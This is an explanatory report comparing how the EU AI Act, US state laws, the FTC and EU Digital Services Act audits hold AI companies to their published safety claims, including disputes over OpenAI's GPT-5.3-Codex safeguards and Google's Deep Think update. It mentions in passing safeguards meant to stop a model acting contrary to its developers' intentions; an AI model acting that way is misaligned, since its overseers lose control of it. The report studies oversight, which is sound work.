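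Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and obtain access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Misleading the Commission in response to a formal request is itself an offence, but the Act has no equivalent ban on misleading the public on a help page about a model's filters.

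### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois' SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York does. An annual audit could show that a company has stopped following its framework, but it would reveal a misdescribed filter only if it covered the filter.

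The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power over published descriptions. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the agency treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decisions. The FTC could bring a case even if the harm wasn't catastrophic, for example if a provider advertised that it announces every switch to a weaker model but made thousands of unannounced switches for paying users. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

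In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency can compel companies to produce internal records, including deployment logs that outside testers don't have. The investigation alone doesn't establish that any company deceived customers.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House the same month covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so it imposes no legal penalty on a company that breaks it.

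| Rule | What companies must publish | Routine refusals or severe risks | Who may check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content; most other records go to regulators and business customers | Mainly severe risks, though the records include the usage policy | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed | Severe risks | The AI Office and external evaluators | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
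| California SB 53 | A framework, and a report on each new model | Severe risks, plus general limits on use | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new about safeguards | Whatever state law already covers | Auditors that the company chooses to hire | For auditors, loss of designation or registration, and referral to enforcement authorities |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety framework | Severe risks | The state's AI office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
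| FTC Act | Nothing, but claims must not deceive | Both | The FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | No specific duty on refusals | Outside auditors | None |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think

Two releases in February 2026 show how hard it can be to decide whether a company has followed its own framework. Gallagher describes both in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses the companies of breaking their commitments. The companies' replies are therefore reported by one of their critics.

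GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to The Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such a model to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied to critics that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

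SB 53 was already in force, and it has a good-faith exception for false statements about a framework but not for failures to follow one. If the Attorney General accused OpenAI of misleading the public, the company could point to page 29 and argue that its reading was honest and reasonable. If the accusation was that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, a court would have to decide what the framework required, and an honest misreading might not be enough. The ambiguity would still help OpenAI, because the court could judge it only by the rule OpenAI had written.

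Google's dispute concerned whether a model had changed enough to need new tests. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run extra safety evaluations, and their results supported the launch.

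Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, and nobody outside Google can trace the February answers to a particular version.

Google's duties under SB 53 depend largely on whether Deep Think was a new model or Gemini 3 Pro with more time to think. If it was a new model, Google should have published a transparency report no later than when it released the update. If it was Gemini 3 Pro, Google could argue that it had not modified the model, because the law defines frontier models by the computing power used in training. Users would have got a far more capable system either way. SB 53 also lets each developer describe in its framework how it decides that a change is substantial. Google's promise refers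 to performance, and a 53-point gain looks material on any ordinary reading, which makes the lack of published results harder to defend than merely not updating a model card. The Code of Practice addresses the case more directly by listing an increase in computing power at the time of use as an example of a change that can require an updated report.

Gallagher's larger complaint is that companies write the standards they have to meet. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with the framework, and customers might assume the report also covered the more demanding policy. SB 53 would still apply to false statements about the voluntary policy if they concerned catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't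 require Anthropic to follow that policy.

The policy writer Dean Ball argues that this flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher largely accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but wants an independent body to write them, as accounting boards do for companies' financial reports. Such a body could require companies to report a dated error rate on a common test for every biology filter, instead of relying on them to volunteer one.

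### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires independent audits of another kind of automated moderation. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an audit every year. They must give auditors access to the data and premises they need. Auditors may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and they may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

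Article 14 gives these auditors a legal standard for published descriptions. It requires platforms to explain their content restrictions and moderation tools in their terms, including any automated decisions, and to tell users about significant changes. It also requires them to apply their restrictions diligently and objectively. An auditor can therefore compare the published rules with the moderation records and report a mismatch as a breach. The AI laws described above give auditors no equivalent standard for routine refusals.

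Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and several had negative overall opinions. A negative opinion can make a platform's failings look worse than they are, because a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the whole opinion negative. The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful, since they show where the auditor found a breach. Auditors also had to decide what some broadly worded duties required, so they may have held two platforms with the same opinion to different standards.

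The follow-up rules may be the most useful part to copy. A platform whose audit isn't fully positive has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must later publish that report and the audit, apart from confidential material. In the Belfer Center's study of AI evaluations, companies had no documented response to 86% of significant findings. A similar one-month rule would at least require companies to explain why they hadn't acted.

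### Classifier changes that companies need not announce

None of these laws requires a provider to tell the public each time it changes a safety classifier. The table shows how they would apply to six hypothetical changes, assuming the provider has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Change | What the rules appear to require |
|---|---|
| A lower threshold doubles the share of harmless biology questions that the system stops | No announcement |
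| The provider loosens a filter on requests to copy the model's abilities | No announcement |
| More types of account become exempt from the cybersecurity filter | No announcement; possibly an updated report to the AI Office |
| A retrained weapons filter misses slightly more requests, and the provider still considers the risk acceptable | No announcement |
| A retrained weapons filter misses so many requests that the provider's safety case no longer holds | An updated report to the AI Office; the public might get a summary |
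| The provider stops notifying users of fallbacks, but its help page still promises a notice | No announcement, but leaving the promise in place could deceive customers |

Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter seems closest to the fourth row. The company announced the change and the drop in fallbacks, though neither SB 53 nor the AI Act appears to have required it to. Anthropic's invisible limit on frontier model development would have been hard to bring under SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include weaker help with building language models. The FTC might have had a case if Anthropic had promised customers that it never weakened answers, but the company had disclosed the limit in its system card.

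The provider in the fifth row might also break SB 53 if its framework promised a particular level of protection, though a vaguer framework would avoid this. Similarly, the provider in the last row could remove most of its legal risk by deleting the promise from its help page, which would leave customers with no notices and no published claim to test.
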